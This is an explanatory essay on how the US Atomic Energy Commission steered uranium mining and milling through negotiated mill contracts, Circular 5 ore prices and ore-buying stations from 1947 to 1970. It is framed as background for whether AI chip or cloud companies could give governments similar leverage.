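# How the Atomic Energy Commission controlled uranium through mill contracts, and whether AI chip factories or cloud companies offer the same leverage

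## Uranium milling and the state of supply in 1947

Between 1947 and 1970 the United States government bought uranium for its nuclear weapons from private companies in the American West. The buyer was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency that took over the atomic bomb program from the Army. The AEC bought some ore, but it mainly wanted concentrate, a powder rich in uranium oxide that mills extract from the ore. It therefore signed multiyear contracts with the companies that owned mills, and those contracts became its main means of steering the industry, including the mines. A government that wants to steer artificial intelligence faces a similar choice between trying to track individual chips and dealing with the few companies that make the chips or own the large data centers. How much the uranium case helps with that choice depends first on what a mill did and how little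 milling the country had when the AEC began.

Albrethsen and McGinley's *Summary History of Domestic Uranium Procurement Under U.S. Atomic Energy Commission Contracts* (1982), compiled for the Department of Energy from old AEC records, covers the chemistry and contracts of each mill in the program.

### From ore to concentrate

Most of the ore American mills treated in the late 1940s was sandstone containing less than one percent uranium. A mill separates the uranium from the sand to produce a concentrate, also called yellowcake, which engineers measure as U3O8, a uranium oxide.

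The mill at Gunnison, Colorado, which opened in 1958, is a convenient example because it produced only uranium. Machines crushed the ore and ground it until it would pass through a fine sieve. The ground ore was then leached for 15 hours in sulfuric acid, with sodium chlorate added as an oxidant, which dissolved the uranium but left most of the rock solid. The slurry next went through four stages of washing and settling, with the liquid and solids moving in opposite directions. The washed solids, called tailings, went to a waste heap.

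The remaining acid solution contained uranium, iron and other impurities. The mill mixed it with an organic solvent that takes up uranium, stripped the uranium from the solvent with sodium carbonate, and filtered out the iron. Operators then broke down the carbonate with more sulfuric acid and added magnesia until the solution was almost neutral, which made the uranium precipitate as a solid called yellowcake. They dried the yellowcake, packed it and shipped it to the AEC's office at Grand Junction, Colorado. Other mills leached the ore with soda instead of acid, or roasted it first, but followed much the same order.

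The weight of ore needed to make a ton of uranium oxide largely explains where the mills were built. At Naturita, a small mill in a river canyon in western Colorado, the ore averaged 0.30% uranium oxide, so each short ton (2,000 pounds) of ore held 6 pounds of oxide. A mill that recovered 80% of that would get 4.8 pounds per ton and need about 417 tons of ore to make a ton of oxide. Naturita needed slightly more. Over ten and a half years under AEC contract, it treated 594,568 tons of ore and produced about 2.72 million pounds of oxide, or one ton of oxide for every 437 tons of ore. The Gunnison mill recovered 88% of its oxide, but its ore averaged only 0.15%, so it needed about 745 tons.

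A company that mills ore far from the mine pays to haul the sand along with the uranium. The Vanadium Corporation of America closed its Naturita mill in 1958 and began sending ore from the district to its other mill at Durango. In 1961 it built a plant on the old site to reduce the weight it had to haul. The plant washed out the finest particles, called slimes, which usually make up 10 to 25% of an ore's weight, and the company trucked them to Durango. The slimes held 84% of the uranium. Concentrate can be shipped anywhere, because one truckload holds the uranium from hundreds of truckloads of rock. A mill also needed water and fuel, and Albrethsen and McGinley record that Naturita's builders picked the site for its combination of ore, water and coal.

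Mills were usually near the mines, but not always. The Vitro Corporation's mill in Salt Lake City, in a converted wartime alumina plant, got most of its ore from the other end of Utah. Still, most mine owners could afford to haul their ore to only a few mills, and a bomb program could not use the ore until a mill had treated it.

### The vanadium connection

In 1947 the plants whose staff knew how to extract uranium from American ore were vanadium plants. Vanadium, a metal used to harden steel, occurs together with uranium in a yellow mineral called carnotite on the Colorado Plateau, the high desert where Colorado, Utah, Arizona and New Mexico meet. From about 1910 to the mid-1920s, miners dug these deposits for radium, which uranium produces as it decays. Large mines in the Belgian Congo then undercut them, according to Thompson's *How yellowcake shaped the West*. Companies began reopening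 the deposits for vanadium in 1936.

The ore contained both vanadium and uranium, and the mills discarded the uranium. They usually ground the ore, roasted it with salt (7 or 8% by weight at Naturita) and soaked it in water. Roasting with salt makes the vanadium soluble, so the water carried the vanadium off and left most of the uranium in the sand. Tailings containing a little uranium piled up beside every mill.

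Recovering the uranium required a different liquid and some extra steps, but hardly any new machinery at the front of the plant. Naturita's operators replaced the water with a sodium carbonate solution, which also dissolves uranium. They acidified and boiled this solution to produce artificial carnotite, a yellow cake that still contained about 20% vanadium and other impurities. They then melted the cake with salt, soda ash and either sawdust or fuel oil, which turned the uranium into a black oxide that does not dissolve in water and the vanadium into a form that does. Finally, they washed out the vanadium, then filtered and dried the oxide.

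Naturita's ore contained more than five times as much vanadium oxide (1.68%) as uranium oxide (0.30%). A mill running at full capacity for uranium therefore also produced a great deal of vanadium, whether or not steelmakers wanted it, which is why the AEC later bought vanadium as well.

### Wartime processing for the bomb

The federal government was already paying for vanadium when the Army began looking for uranium. In December 1941 the government formed the Metals Reserve Company to buy strategic materials. The company raised the price of vanadium ore and set out to stockpile five million pounds. With that help, five vanadium plants ran on the Colorado Plateau during the war.

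The Manhattan Engineer District, the Army organization that built the atomic bomb, was formed in August 1942. Its best sources of uranium were the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo and the Eldorado mine in northern Canada. According to Chenoweth's *Grand Junction and the Manhattan Project*, its officers inspected nine vanadium mills in December 1942 and concluded that the mills' tailings were the best domestic source. *Raw Materials Activities of the Manhattan Project on the Colorado Plateau* (Chenoweth 1997) describes the contracts that resulted, plant by plant.

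Two companies did most of the work, and the larger supplier was United States Vanadium Corporation, a subsidiary of the chemical company Union Carbide. Since 1939 it had run a small pilot plant at Uravan, Colorado, that extracted crude uranium sludge from tailings. The Army got the company to build a bigger sludge plant there at the company's own expense, and bought the sludge at a price per unit. The company also built and ran plants for the Army at Uravan and Durango, and a small refinery at Grand Junction, on cost-plus-fixed-fee terms, under which the government repaid its costs and added a set fee. So before the AEC existed, the government was already buying uranium from a company's plant on the Plateau and paying a fee to have its own plants run there.

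The whole effort was secret. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, Philip Leahy, the lieutenant who set up the refinery, learned where he was going only when he got off the train. He put his office in a log cabin on a former gravel pit by the Gunnison River. Chenoweth, who corresponded with Leahy, writes that Leahy did not know what the uranium was for until after the bombing of Japan. The AEC later ran its western uranium buying from the same site.

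The Vanadium Corporation of America was the second supplier. At Naturita it changed its process to make a sludge containing 45 to 50% uranium oxide, which was sold at a unit price and sent to a Pennsylvania plant for further treatment. It also sold the Army its old tailings. The company operated another mill at Monticello, Utah, which another federal body had paid for, and uranium sludge from there went to the Army as well. Thompson holds that the Monticello mill was meant for uranium from the start and that vanadium was a cover story. The dates make this doubtful. The company opened an ore depot there in late 1940, and the War Production Board approved the mill in September 1941, nine months before the Army took charge of the bomb project. The agreement to make uranium sludge came only in January 1943. The AEC bought the Monticello mill in 1948 and paid contractors to run it. It also bought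 the Durango mill, but leased it to the Vanadium Corporation, which later bought it.

Chenoweth takes his totals from the Army's own history of the project. The last column is simple division.

| Source | Pounds of uranium oxide | Share | Cost per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shinkolobwe mine, Belgian Congo | 13,966,000 | 74% | $1.39 |
| Eldorado mine, Canada | 2,274,000 | 12% | $2.23 |
| Colorado Plateau | 2,698,000 | 14% | $0.77 |

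The total comes to about 9,470 tons, close to Albrethsen and McGinley's round figure of 10,000 tons for the Army's purchases by the start of 1947. They put the domestic share at about 15%. U.S. Vanadium supplied 1,782,000 pounds of the domestic uranium and the Vanadium Corporation of America supplied 460,000, together 83% of it. Metals Reserve was third with 270,000 pounds.

The American uranium looks cheap partly because vanadium buyers had already paid to dig, haul and crush the rock that the tailings came from. That price is therefore a poor guide to what uranium would cost from ore mined for the purpose, and Chenoweth does not state whether the price includes the Army's spending on the plants it owned. Once the plants had worked through the old heaps, any further uranium had to come from fresh ore.

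### What the AEC took over

The vanadium market failed before the war ended because the government had all the vanadium it needed by early 1944 and stopped buying. Metals Reserve closed the Monticello mill that February. Durango shut in August 1945 and Uravan the same year. Rifle, a third Union Carbide mill, followed in 1946, and Monticello, which had reopened for a time, closed again. Crews tore down the uranium sludge plants at Durango and Uravan, and the equipment was sold. Leahy's office closed in March 1946, when the refinery still had six months of sludge to process.

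By the end of 1946, uranium production was practically nil. One vanadium plant was still running, at half capacity. Albrethsen and McGinley do not name it, but it was probably Naturita, which by their account operated from 1939 until 1958 while the others opened and shut. Fifteen mines on the Colorado Plateau employed 55 men. The plant and mine figures come from a 1950 speech by Jesse Johnson, who ran the AEC's raw materials operations. He had some reason to stress how low production had started, but the closure of the other mills supports his account.

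Known ore reserves were also small. During the war the Army had hired another Union Carbide subsidiary, Union Mines Development Corporation, to survey the world's uranium while posing as an ordinary mining company. On the Plateau its geologists counted 16.5 million pounds of uranium oxide in ore that averaged 0.20%, but they inferred much of that from the geology. The AEC later put the 1947 figure at 4.4 million pounds, less than a quarter of what the Army had bought in the preceding four or five years, though Chenoweth considers that estimate conservative. The survey also left out the ore of the second-largest domestic producer, the Vanadium Corporation of America, which knew that Union Mines belonged to its competitor and would not let the geologists into its mines.

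The AEC took charge at midnight on December 31, 1946. Uranium was the basic raw material of nuclear weapons, and nearly three-quarters of the wartime supply had come from a single mine in a Belgian colony. Albrethsen and McGinley describe the supply in prospect as desperately short of defense needs. The agency also had the longer-term task of promoting peaceful uses of atomic energy, which later gave it a reason to keep a domestic uranium industry alive after the military shortage had passed.

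*Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments* (Udell 1976) reprints the law that gave the AEC its buying power. Section 5 directed the AEC to acquire as much "source material" as it judged necessary, a term that covered uranium, thorium and sufficiently rich ores of either. The AEC could purchase the material, or requisition or condemn it if it paid just compensation. It could buy without advertising for bids once it certified that national defense required this, which let it negotiate with one company at a time. It could also set guaranteed prices for all source material delivered to it within a stated period. These guarantees mattered a great deal because companies had to spend money on a mine or mill years before they sold any uranium.

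Albrethsen and McGinley describe the uranium concentrate market in the early years of the AEC's program as a monopsony, a market with one buyer. Uranium had once had civilian customers. Vitro, for instance, had bought high-grade carnotite at Moab, Utah, to make colors for ceramics, until the Army purchased its stockpile. That trade was tiny compared with the demand for weapons. Milling was also a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain that nearly all the product passes through and that few operators perform. In 1947 only one plant was operating.

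A sole buyer has the most leverage when its sellers depend on the sale. The vanadium companies had another product, though its market was poor at the time, and they could always stop recovering uranium. The AEC had no other domestic source, and there were hardly any mills, so it had to make milling worthwhile for companies before it could put pressure on them. Its first contract, which took effect in May 1947, was with the Vanadium Corporation of America for the output of the Naturita mill.

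## How the price of concentrate was negotiated

The AEC bargained with the Vanadium Corporation over the price of Naturita's concentrate, and until March 1962 it bargained separately with almost every other milling company. It had no standard price for concentrate in those years, but it published ore prices in a schedule called Circular 5, and its negotiators started from those to work out what a mill's concentrate should cost.

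### What went into the price

A company that wanted a contract first sent the AEC a detailed proposal. The company had to show that it had enough ore, the skill to treat it and the money to build a plant. If it did, the two sides negotiated a contract for a mill that could treat a stated tonnage of ore a day, and a price for each pound of uranium oxide in the concentrate.

Albrethsen and McGinley list what the AEC took into account: the cost of the ore, the cost of hauling it, the estimated cost of milling it, the cost of the plant, the uranium that the mill would lose in processing, and a profit. They give no formula. But the costs mostly arise with each ton of ore, while the AEC paid by the pound of oxide, so the calculation must have looked something like this:

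Price per pound = (ore + haulage + milling + plant cost, all per ton of ore) ÷ (2,000 × grade × recovery) + profit per pound

Grade is the share of the ore's weight that is uranium oxide. Recovery is the share of that oxide that ends up in the concentrate. The 2,000 converts short tons to pounds, so the divisor is the pounds of oxide the mill gets from a short ton of ore. Amortization covers the cost of building the plant through the price of its output.

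The AEC calculated haulage from the average distance the ore would travel to the mill. It valued the ore at Circular 5 prices, whether the company bought it or dug it from its own mines.

### The Circular 5 schedule

Circular 5 took effect in February 1949, merging two earlier circulars and raising the price of uranium in ore. The AEC revised and broadened it in March 1951, and the revised version ran until March 31, 1962. *Uranium Prospecting*, a guide that Oregon's geology department published in *The Ore.-Bin* in November 1954, reprints the revised prices grade by grade.

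The payment for uranium had three parts. The base price started at $1.50 a pound for 0.10% ore and rose by 20 cents with each additional 0.01%, to a maximum of $3.50 at 0.20%. A premium added 75 cents for each pound above four in a ton of ore, and another 25 cents for each pound above ten. A development allowance of 50 cents a pound was meant to pay for finding and opening up more ore.

| Grade | Pounds of oxide per ton | Base price | Premiums | Development allowance | Total per ton | Total per pound |
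|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 2 | $3.00 | none | $1.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| 0.15% | 3 | $7.50 | none | $1.50 | $9.00 | $3.00 |
| 0.20% | 4 | $14.00 | none | $2.00 | $16.00 | $4.00 |
| 0.30% | 6 | $21.00 | $1.50 | $3.00 | $25.50 | $4.25 |
| 0.40% | 8 | $28.00 | $3.00 | $4.00 | $35.00 | $4.38 |
| 1.00% | 20 | $70.00 | $14.50 | $10.00 | $94.50 | $4.73 |

A ton of 0.20% ore contained twice as much uranium as a ton of 0.10% ore, but it sold for four times the price. Above 0.20%, the price per pound rose only slowly.

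Bryant, a mining columnist in a Utah newspaper, printed the original 1949 circular, which set out the AEC's conditions for buying ore. The AEC added a haulage allowance for each ton-mile, up to a maximum distance, and its measurement of the distance was final. A seller who delivered more than 1,000 tons a year had to prove that he had spent the development allowance on development or exploration. The AEC would not accept ore with more than 6% lime. It paid nothing for ore below the minimum grade, and normally kept that ore to cover the cost of weighing, sampling and assaying it.

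The circular also covered the vanadium in the ore, up to ten pounds of vanadium oxide for each pound of uranium oxide. Circular 3, one of the two schedules that Circular 5 replaced, had set the price of vanadium oxide at 31 cents a pound.

Circular 5's guarantee formally applied only to the carnotite and roscoelite ores of the Colorado Plateau (roscoelite is another vanadium mineral), according to *Atomic Energy*, a law review comment on the program (Scott and Heppenstall, 1958). Elsewhere the AEC negotiated its own ore purchases one by one, often on terms that producers reportedly found less attractive. But its mill contracts used the circular's price schedule to measure ore cost in Wyoming and New Mexico as well as on the Plateau, and they required mills to pay other mine owners at least those prices.

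### A worked example

The Mesa mill is an invented example. Its ore price comes from the Circular 5 schedule, and every other figure is an assumption, chosen to be roughly plausible and easy to divide.

The Mesa mill treats 100,000 tons of ore a year, about 300 tons a day. The ore averages 0.30% uranium oxide and the mill recovers 80% of it, a recovery rate close to what the Vanadium Corporation achieved at Naturita and Durango. Each ton of ore yields 2,000 × 0.003 × 0.80 = 4.8 pounds of oxide. The plant cost $3 million to build, which the company must earn back over a five-year contract covering 500,000 tons, or $6 a ton. Haulage costs $3 a ton and milling $10.

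| Item | Per ton of ore | Per pound of oxide sold |
|---|---|---|
| Ore at the Circular 5 price | $25.50 | $5.31 |
| Haulage | $3.00 | $0.63 |
| Milling | $10.00 | $2.08 |
| Plant | $6.00 | $1.25 |
| Total cost | $44.50 | $9.27 |
| Profit | $4.80 | $1.00 |
| Price | $49.30 | $10.27 |

Metallurgical losses are not listed as a separate cost because the total cost is divided by the pounds of oxide sold, which already excludes them. The company pays for six pounds of oxide in each ton of ore and sells 4.8. If it could sell all six, its cost would be $7.42 a pound, so the losses add $1.85 to that.

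Ore makes up more than half the price, so the rule about a company's own ore is important. Suppose the Mesa company owns its mines and can dig ore for $18 a ton. The AEC still counts the ore at $25.50. The company keeps the difference of $7.50 a ton, or $1.56 for each pound it sells, on top of the $1.00 listed as profit in the contract. This gave companies a reason to own mines and to run them cheaply. It also meant that the AEC didn't have to audit the costs of every mine, but it therefore didn't know how much a company with its own mines was earning.

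### The effect of grade and recovery

The next table varies the grade and the recovery but holds the Mesa mill's haulage, milling, plant cost and profit constant. The ore price changes with the grade, as the schedule requires.

| Grade | Ore price per ton | Price at 80% recovery | Price at 90% recovery | Price at 95% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | $9.00 | $12.67 | $11.37 | $10.82 |
| 0.20% | $16.00 | $11.94 | $10.72 | $10.21 |
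| 0.30% | $25.50 | $10.27 | $9.24 | $8.81 |
| 0.40% | $35.00 | $9.44 | $8.50 | $8.11 |

Haulage, milling and plant cost $19 a ton whatever the ore contains. Ore at 0.30% yields 4.8 pounds a ton, so these costs add $3.96 to the price of each pound. Ore at 0.15% yields 2.4 pounds, so they add $7.92. The Circular 5 schedule partly offset this increase because poorer ore was cheaper per pound. If the AEC had counted 0.15% ore at the $4.25 a pound that 0.30% ore earned, the Mesa price would have been $14.23 instead of $12.67.

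Two of the real mills show that recovery and size could matter more than grade. The Vanadium Corporation's small mill at Hite, in Utah's White Canyon district, had some of the richest ore in the program, averaging 0.43%. But it recovered only 57% of the uranium and treated just 26,358 tons of ore in four and a half years, and the AEC paid it an average of $13.93 a pound. The Kermac mill at Ambrosia Lake, New Mexico, treated 13.2 million tons of ore averaging 0.21%, recovered 97% of the uranium, and received an average of $7.49 a pound, the lowest price of any mill. At the revised schedule's prices, the ore alone would have cost Hite about $7.77 for each pound of oxide it produced, which is more than Kermac's average price.

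The AEC fixed prices from estimates made before a mill opened, so the company took the risk that the ore would be poorer than expected. This happened at Gunnison, where the ore averaged 0.24% in 1958 and had fallen to between 0.10% and 0.14% by 1960. The AEC's yearly average price there stayed between $9.33 and $9.76, but the company made up for the poorer ore by processing more of it, running a plant rated at 200 tons a day at about 350.

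A company could also do better than the estimates. If the Mesa mill raised its recovery from 80% to 90% halfway through its contract, its cost would fall by $1.03 a pound and its profit would double. The AEC could not lower the price to reflect such a gain until the next negotiation. It was well informed in those talks because the contracts required each company to report its operating data, including ore tonnage, ore grade and recovery, and the AEC had cost figures from its own pilot plant at Grand Junction.

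The method did not work when no one could estimate the costs. In 1958 the Cotter Corporation set up a pilot plant at Canon City, Colorado, to learn how to treat ores from the mountains west of Denver. Neither side knew what production would cost, so the AEC paid $8.00 a pound, the price it had announced for 1962 onward.

### Contract length, delivery and settlement

Albrethsen and McGinley write that the AEC at first signed contracts for five years or more so that a company could pay off its plant before the contract ended. Contract length mattered because the AEC was the only buyer and a mill had almost no other use. To recover its $3 million in only three years, the Mesa company would need $11.10 a pound instead of $10.27. Over ten years, it would need $9.65.

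The first contracts were shorter than five years. Naturita's initial term was a little over two years, and Union Carbide's Rifle mill got nine months and then two years. Both mills already existed, so their owners only had to add equipment. Durango, a leased plant, got a contract of nearly five years starting in October 1948.

The AEC's guarantees ended on March 31, 1962, and it wrote many of its 1956 contracts to end that day. The company that signed for the Gunnison mill in November 1956 had a contract of more than five years, but the mill did not start until January 1958, which left four years and three months to earn back its cost.

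In return for the long commitment, every contract until May 8, 1958 required the company to deliver its entire production to the AEC, up to a yearly maximum that limited what the AEC had to buy. A company that produced more could not sell the excess elsewhere, because private sales were not yet legal. In May 1958 the AEC announced that it would license private sales for peaceful uses, and later contracts let companies sell elsewhere, at first only with the AEC's written consent. No company made such a sale until 1966.

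The AEC could enforce these terms because concentrate is easy to measure. The AEC weighed and sampled each lot, then it and the company each analyzed a representative sample, exchanged results and agreed on the number of pounds to pay for. The two sides rarely differed by much. Over more than fifteen years, the Climax mill at Grand Junction recorded shipments of 9,426,097 pounds, and the AEC paid for 9,425,891. The gap was wider at Naturita, where the AEC paid for 2% more than the mill had recorded.

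Measurement was far worse inside the mills. Durango's books show an unaccountable loss of 809,253 pounds of oxide, about 8% of what went in, and Naturita's show a loss of 10.8%. The AEC could not have policed the industry accurately by comparing the ore entering a mill with the concentrate leaving it. It paid for what arrived at Grand Junction, and the company bore the losses unless the negotiators had allowed for them in the price.

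### What the AEC paid

The AEC's average annual price rose until fiscal 1953 (July 1952 to June 1953) and then fell for most of the rest of the program. The averages include concentrate from the AEC's own mill at Monticello, valued at its production cost.

| Fiscal year | Pounds of oxide (millions) | Average price per pound |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 0.23 | $7.14 |
| 1950 | 0.65 | $9.11 |
| 1953 | 1.94 | $12.35 |
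| 1955 | 4.25 | $12.25 |
| 1957 | 15.01 | $10.49 |
| 1959 | 30.06 | $9.12 |
| 1961 | 35.29 | $8.50 |
| 1966 | 20.36 | $8.00 |
| 1969 | 14.25 | $6.99 |
| 1971 | 2.59 | $5.54 |
| Whole program | 347.33 | $8.52 |

The early rise probably has two causes. The AEC raised the price of ore in 1949, which raised the price of concentrate because mills' prices included the cost of ore. New mills also began to deliver while they were still paying for their plants. The AEC bought only 13.1 million pounds through June 1955, less than 4% of the program's total, so these high prices had little effect on the average over all the years, which is $8.52 a pound.

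The successive contracts of three mills, Durango, Climax and Vitro's in Salt Lake City, show the fall in price more clearly than the yearly averages, which also change whenever a new mill opens. Climax Uranium opened its mill in 1951 in a former sugar beet plant and was the first company in the country to design a mill mainly for uranium.

| Mill | Contract | Pounds bought (millions) | Average price | Left after ore at Circular 5 prices |
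|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durango | October 1948 to June 1958 | 4.24 | $11.27 | $5.98 |
| Durango | July 1958 to March 1961 | 2.51 | $8.02 | $2.73 |
| Climax | July 1950 to July 1960 | 4.68 | $10.71 | $6.18 |
| Climax | August 1960 to December 1966 | 4.74 | $8.00 | $3.47 |
| Vitro | October 1951 to September 1956 | 1.98 | $14.30 | $9.49 |
| Vitro | October 1956 to December 1961 | 6.42 | $10.23 | $5.42 |
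| Vitro | From January 1962 | 1.17 | $8.04 | Circular 5 expired in March 1962 |

The last column estimates how much of the price of a pound of concentrate was left, after the cost of the ore, to cover haulage, milling, the plant and profit. The ore cost is calculated from the revised schedule, using each mill's average grade and recovery over its whole life. The estimate leaves out vanadium, which Durango and Climax also sold. The circular held the price of ore steady until April 1962, so the AEC could lower the price of concentrate only by reducing the remainder, which fell by more than half at Durango.

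Prices fell partly because the plants had been paid off. In the Mesa example, that takes only $1.25 off the price, while the price at Durango fell by $3.25. The mills had also grown, which spread their fixed costs over more pounds. Durango went from 175 tons a day in 1949 to 750 by 1958, and Vitro went from about 100 to 600.

The AEC was also in a stronger position. In October 1957 it announced that expanding production was no longer in the government's interest, and four months later the Vanadium Corporation signed its $8.02 contract for Durango. By then the AEC had also named $8 as its price from 1962, and it seems to have used that figure in negotiations well before 1962. Climax's second contract, signed in September 1960, averaged $8.00 from the start, although the price was officially negotiated until April 1962.

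Vitro signed its second contract in October 1956, when the AEC still wanted more uranium, and got $10.23. The date may not fully explain the price. About 95% of Vitro's ore came from independent mines and AEC stockpiles, so Vitro had to pay the Circular 5 price for nearly all of it. The Durango mill got 53% of its ore from mines the Vanadium Corporation controlled, and Climax got about two-thirds from its own mines. Those companies may have been able to accept a lower price for concentrate because they were also earning a margin on the ore.

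### Why the AEC bought vanadium

The price formula leaves out the vanadium that came with the Plateau's uranium. Under its AEC contract, the Naturita mill produced 13.5 million pounds of vanadium oxide, five times its output of uranium oxide. A company that could not sell its vanadium had a reason to run its mill more slowly, which would have reduced uranium output too.

The AEC removed that reason to slow down by promising, in its contracts with vanadium producers, to buy, within limits, the vanadium oxide they could not sell commercially, at $0.98475 a pound. Between fiscal 1949 and fiscal 1959 it took 28.6 million pounds from six mills, worth about $28 million at that price. Union Carbide's Uravan mill supplied the most, 34%, and the AEC's own mill at Monticello supplied 8%.

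The promise served private mills mainly as insurance, since the AEC took only 23% of the vanadium Naturita made and 15.6% of Durango's. Still, the price was high enough to make recovery worthwhile. A ton of average Durango ore held 31 pounds of vanadium oxide, for which a miner would get $9.61 at 31 cents a pound. The mill recovered 70% of the oxide, about 21.7 pounds, worth $21.37 at the AEC's price. That left the mill $11.76 a ton to cover the cost of recovery.

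Some mills had no circuit for extracting vanadium. Vitro's was one of them in the mid-1950s, when its ore averaged 0.7% vanadium oxide. Where recovery did not look economic, the AEC let the vanadium go to the tailings, and it sometimes reimbursed mills for the vanadium in ore they had bought.

The AEC gave most of its vanadium to the General Services Administration, which kept the government's stockpile of strategic materials. The government eventually sold all of it by competitive bidding, for somewhat more than the AEC had paid. The guarantee that kept the Plateau's mills running at full capacity therefore cost the government little apart from storage and the use of the money until the vanadium was sold.

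### The flat price after March 1962

In May 1956 the AEC announced a flat price of $8 a pound for concentrate delivered from April 1962 to the end of 1966, whatever a mill's costs. It also said it would stop buying ore and guaranteeing ore prices. Scott and Heppenstall read this as a compromise in which the AEC would keep supporting producers, but less directly, so that they could get used to a private market. In a few contracts the AEC paid more than $8 a pound because the company had not been able to pay off its plant by March 1962.

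The AEC had previously started from the price of ore. Under the flat price, the mill had to work back from $8 to find out what it could afford to pay a miner. At the Mesa mill, a ton of ore would bring in $38.40. Once the plant was paid off, haulage, milling and the same profit would take $17.80, leaving $20.60 for the ore, compared with $25.50 under Circular 5.

The AEC kept the $8 price through 1968. For 1969 and 1970 it again based prices on costs, which were now audited. Eleven companies had agreed to deliver some of their concentrate later than planned, and in return the AEC bought an equal extra amount in those two years. For concentrate from a company's own ore, the AEC paid 85% of the company's audited production cost per pound from 1963 to 1968, plus $1.60, up to a maximum of $6.70. It paid $6.70 for concentrate from purchased ore, whatever the company's costs. For its own ore, a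 company with costs of $4 got $5.00 and one with costs of $6 got $6.70, so the lower-cost producer made 30 cents more on each pound. Union Carbide's mill in the Gas Hills of Wyoming delivered only concentrate from its own ore in those years. Its lowest yearly average price was $5.37, which implies an audited cost of about $4.44 a pound under the formula.

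## How mill contracts controlled the mines

In the year to June 1957, 727 shippers delivered uranium ore in the United States, and only six shipped more than 100,000 tons, according to AEC figures that Scott and Heppenstall cite. By March 1958, shippers could sell to sixteen mills, fifteen of them privately owned. The AEC bargained at length with the private mills' owners and used its contracts with them to set the terms on which most miners sold their ore.

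The AEC could do this because miners had few places to sell. By law, they could sell only to buyers with an AEC license, and haulage costs limited their choice further. The private mills sold their concentrate to the AEC, so the agency ended up paying for the ore whichever mill the miner chose.

### What the contracts required of the mills

Until April 1962, the AEC required every milling company to pay independent producers (mine owners without a mill) at least the Circular 5 price for the uranium in their ore, including premiums and allowances.

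The invented Mesa mill from the previous section shows why the miners needed this rule. The price of Mesa's concentrate covers ore at $25.50 a ton. Without the rule, if Mesa were the only mill within reach, it could offer a neighboring miner $20 a ton and keep the $5.50 that the AEC had meant for the miner. The miner would have to accept or leave the ore in the ground.

A price rule did not help a miner if the mill refused his ore, and milling companies had a reason to prefer their own. Mesa, for example, earns its extra $7.50 a ton only on ore from its own mine. The contracts therefore generally required a mill to buy ore that independent miners offered, up to a stated percentage of the ore it needed.

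The AEC set that percentage mill by mill. A company applying for a contract had to estimate how much ore other mines near the site could supply. Texas-Zinc Minerals' July 1956 contract for a mill at Mexican Hat, in southern Utah, set the limit at 20% of the mill's ore, and an August 1958 amendment raised it to 50%. The independents had no representative in these negotiations, although both sides knew the result would decide how much the nearby mines could sell.

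In some contracts the AEC also agreed to buy additional concentrate made from independent ore that the AEC might direct to the mill. The Cotter Corporation's second contract went further and required the company to accept ore that the AEC had already bought. This ore came from the Shirley Basin in Wyoming to Cotter's mill at Canon City, Colorado. The AEC supplied about 23% of all the ore Cotter purchased.

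The mill operator alone decided whether his process could treat a particular miner's ore. The U.S. Court of Claims, which examined the program in a 1960s lawsuit, had no evidence that the AEC had ever told a mill to take one miner's ore over another's. An individual miner had no guarantee of a sale, even though independents as a group could count on a share of the mill's capacity.

Albrethsen and McGinley record where many of the mills got their ore while selling to the AEC. The Canon City figures in the table are calculated from the shares they give.

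| Mill | Mines the company controlled | Independent mines | AEC stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuba City, Arizona | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Canon City, Colorado | under 8% | about 71% | about 21% |
| Naturita, Colorado | 51% | 49% | none listed |
| Durango, Colorado | 53% | 47% | none listed |
| Phillips, Ambrosia Lake, New Mexico | 57% | 41% | 2% |
| Rifle, Colorado | 62% | 38% | none listed |
| Homestake-Sapin, Grants, New Mexico | 84% | 16% | under 0.5% |
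| Kermac, Ambrosia Lake, New Mexico | 93% | 4% | 1% |
| Bluewater, New Mexico | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| Gunnison, Colorado | 94% | 6% | none listed |

The companies with low figures at the bottom could still have met their contracts, which only required them to buy ore that independents offered. The purchase clause mattered most on the Colorado Plateau, which had hundreds of small mines and where the clause affected close to half of a typical mill's ore. Independents supplied only about 8% of the ore at Kermac, Bluewater and Homestake-Sapin, which together treated about 35 million tons, two-fifths of all the ore milled in the program. The AEC reached most of the New Mexico mines because the company that signed the mill contract also controlled the mine.

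### Ore-buying stations

These clauses were useless in a district without a mill. Companies would not build a mill until miners had shown there was enough ore, and miners had little reason to dig ore that nobody nearby would buy. The AEC got around this by buying ore itself.

The AEC opened its first ore-buying station at Monticello, Utah, in 1948, and later opened others in new districts that looked likely to produce enough ore for a mill. The AEC or its agent weighed and sampled each delivery, paid for the uranium found in the assay, and stockpiled the ore. Miners needed a written contract to deliver ore, except at Monticello, where each miner could deliver up to 1,000 tons a year without one. The AEC generally paid Circular 5 prices, with local changes such as paying less for ore high in lime or nothing for vanadium. When a company built a mill nearby, the AEC sold it the stockpiled ore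 and later bought the uranium back as concentrate.

In July 1955, for example, the Rare Metals Corporation signed a mill contract for Tuba City, on the Navajo reservation in northern Arizona. In February 1956, while the company was still building the mill, the AEC opened an ore-buying station there in a sampling plant leased from Rare Metals. The mill started in June. The AEC had bought 40,782 tons of ore at the station by mid-1957, and it sold Rare Metals 58,093 tons, some of it from other stations. The ore it sold was more than seven months' supply at the mill's initial rating of 260 tons a day.

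The next table shows when seven of the stations bought ore and when a mill opened in the same place. The buying years are fiscal years, which ended in June.

| Station | Years of buying | Tons bought | Mill opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluewater, New Mexico | 1952–1958 | 320,726 | October 1953 |
| Shiprock, New Mexico | 1952–1958 | 129,638 | November 1954 |
| Edgemont, South Dakota | 1953–1958 | 105,250 | July 1956 |
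| Moab, Utah | 1954–1960 | 687,685 | October 1956 |
| Riverton, Wyoming | 1955–1958 | 152,701 | November 1958 |
| Tuba City, Arizona | 1956–1957 | 40,782 | June 1956 |
| Grants, New Mexico | 1957–1959 | 95,228 | February 1958 |

The AEC often kept buying ore for a year or more after the mill opened, which suggests that a new mill could not always take all the ore its district produced. Some districts never got a mill. In 1950 Jesse Johnson, the AEC's head of raw materials, told miners that the agency did not guarantee them one. The AEC bought 130,674 tons at Marysvale, Utah, and 23,885 tons at Globe, Arizona, but no company with an AEC contract built a mill in either place, so the ore had to go elsewhere.

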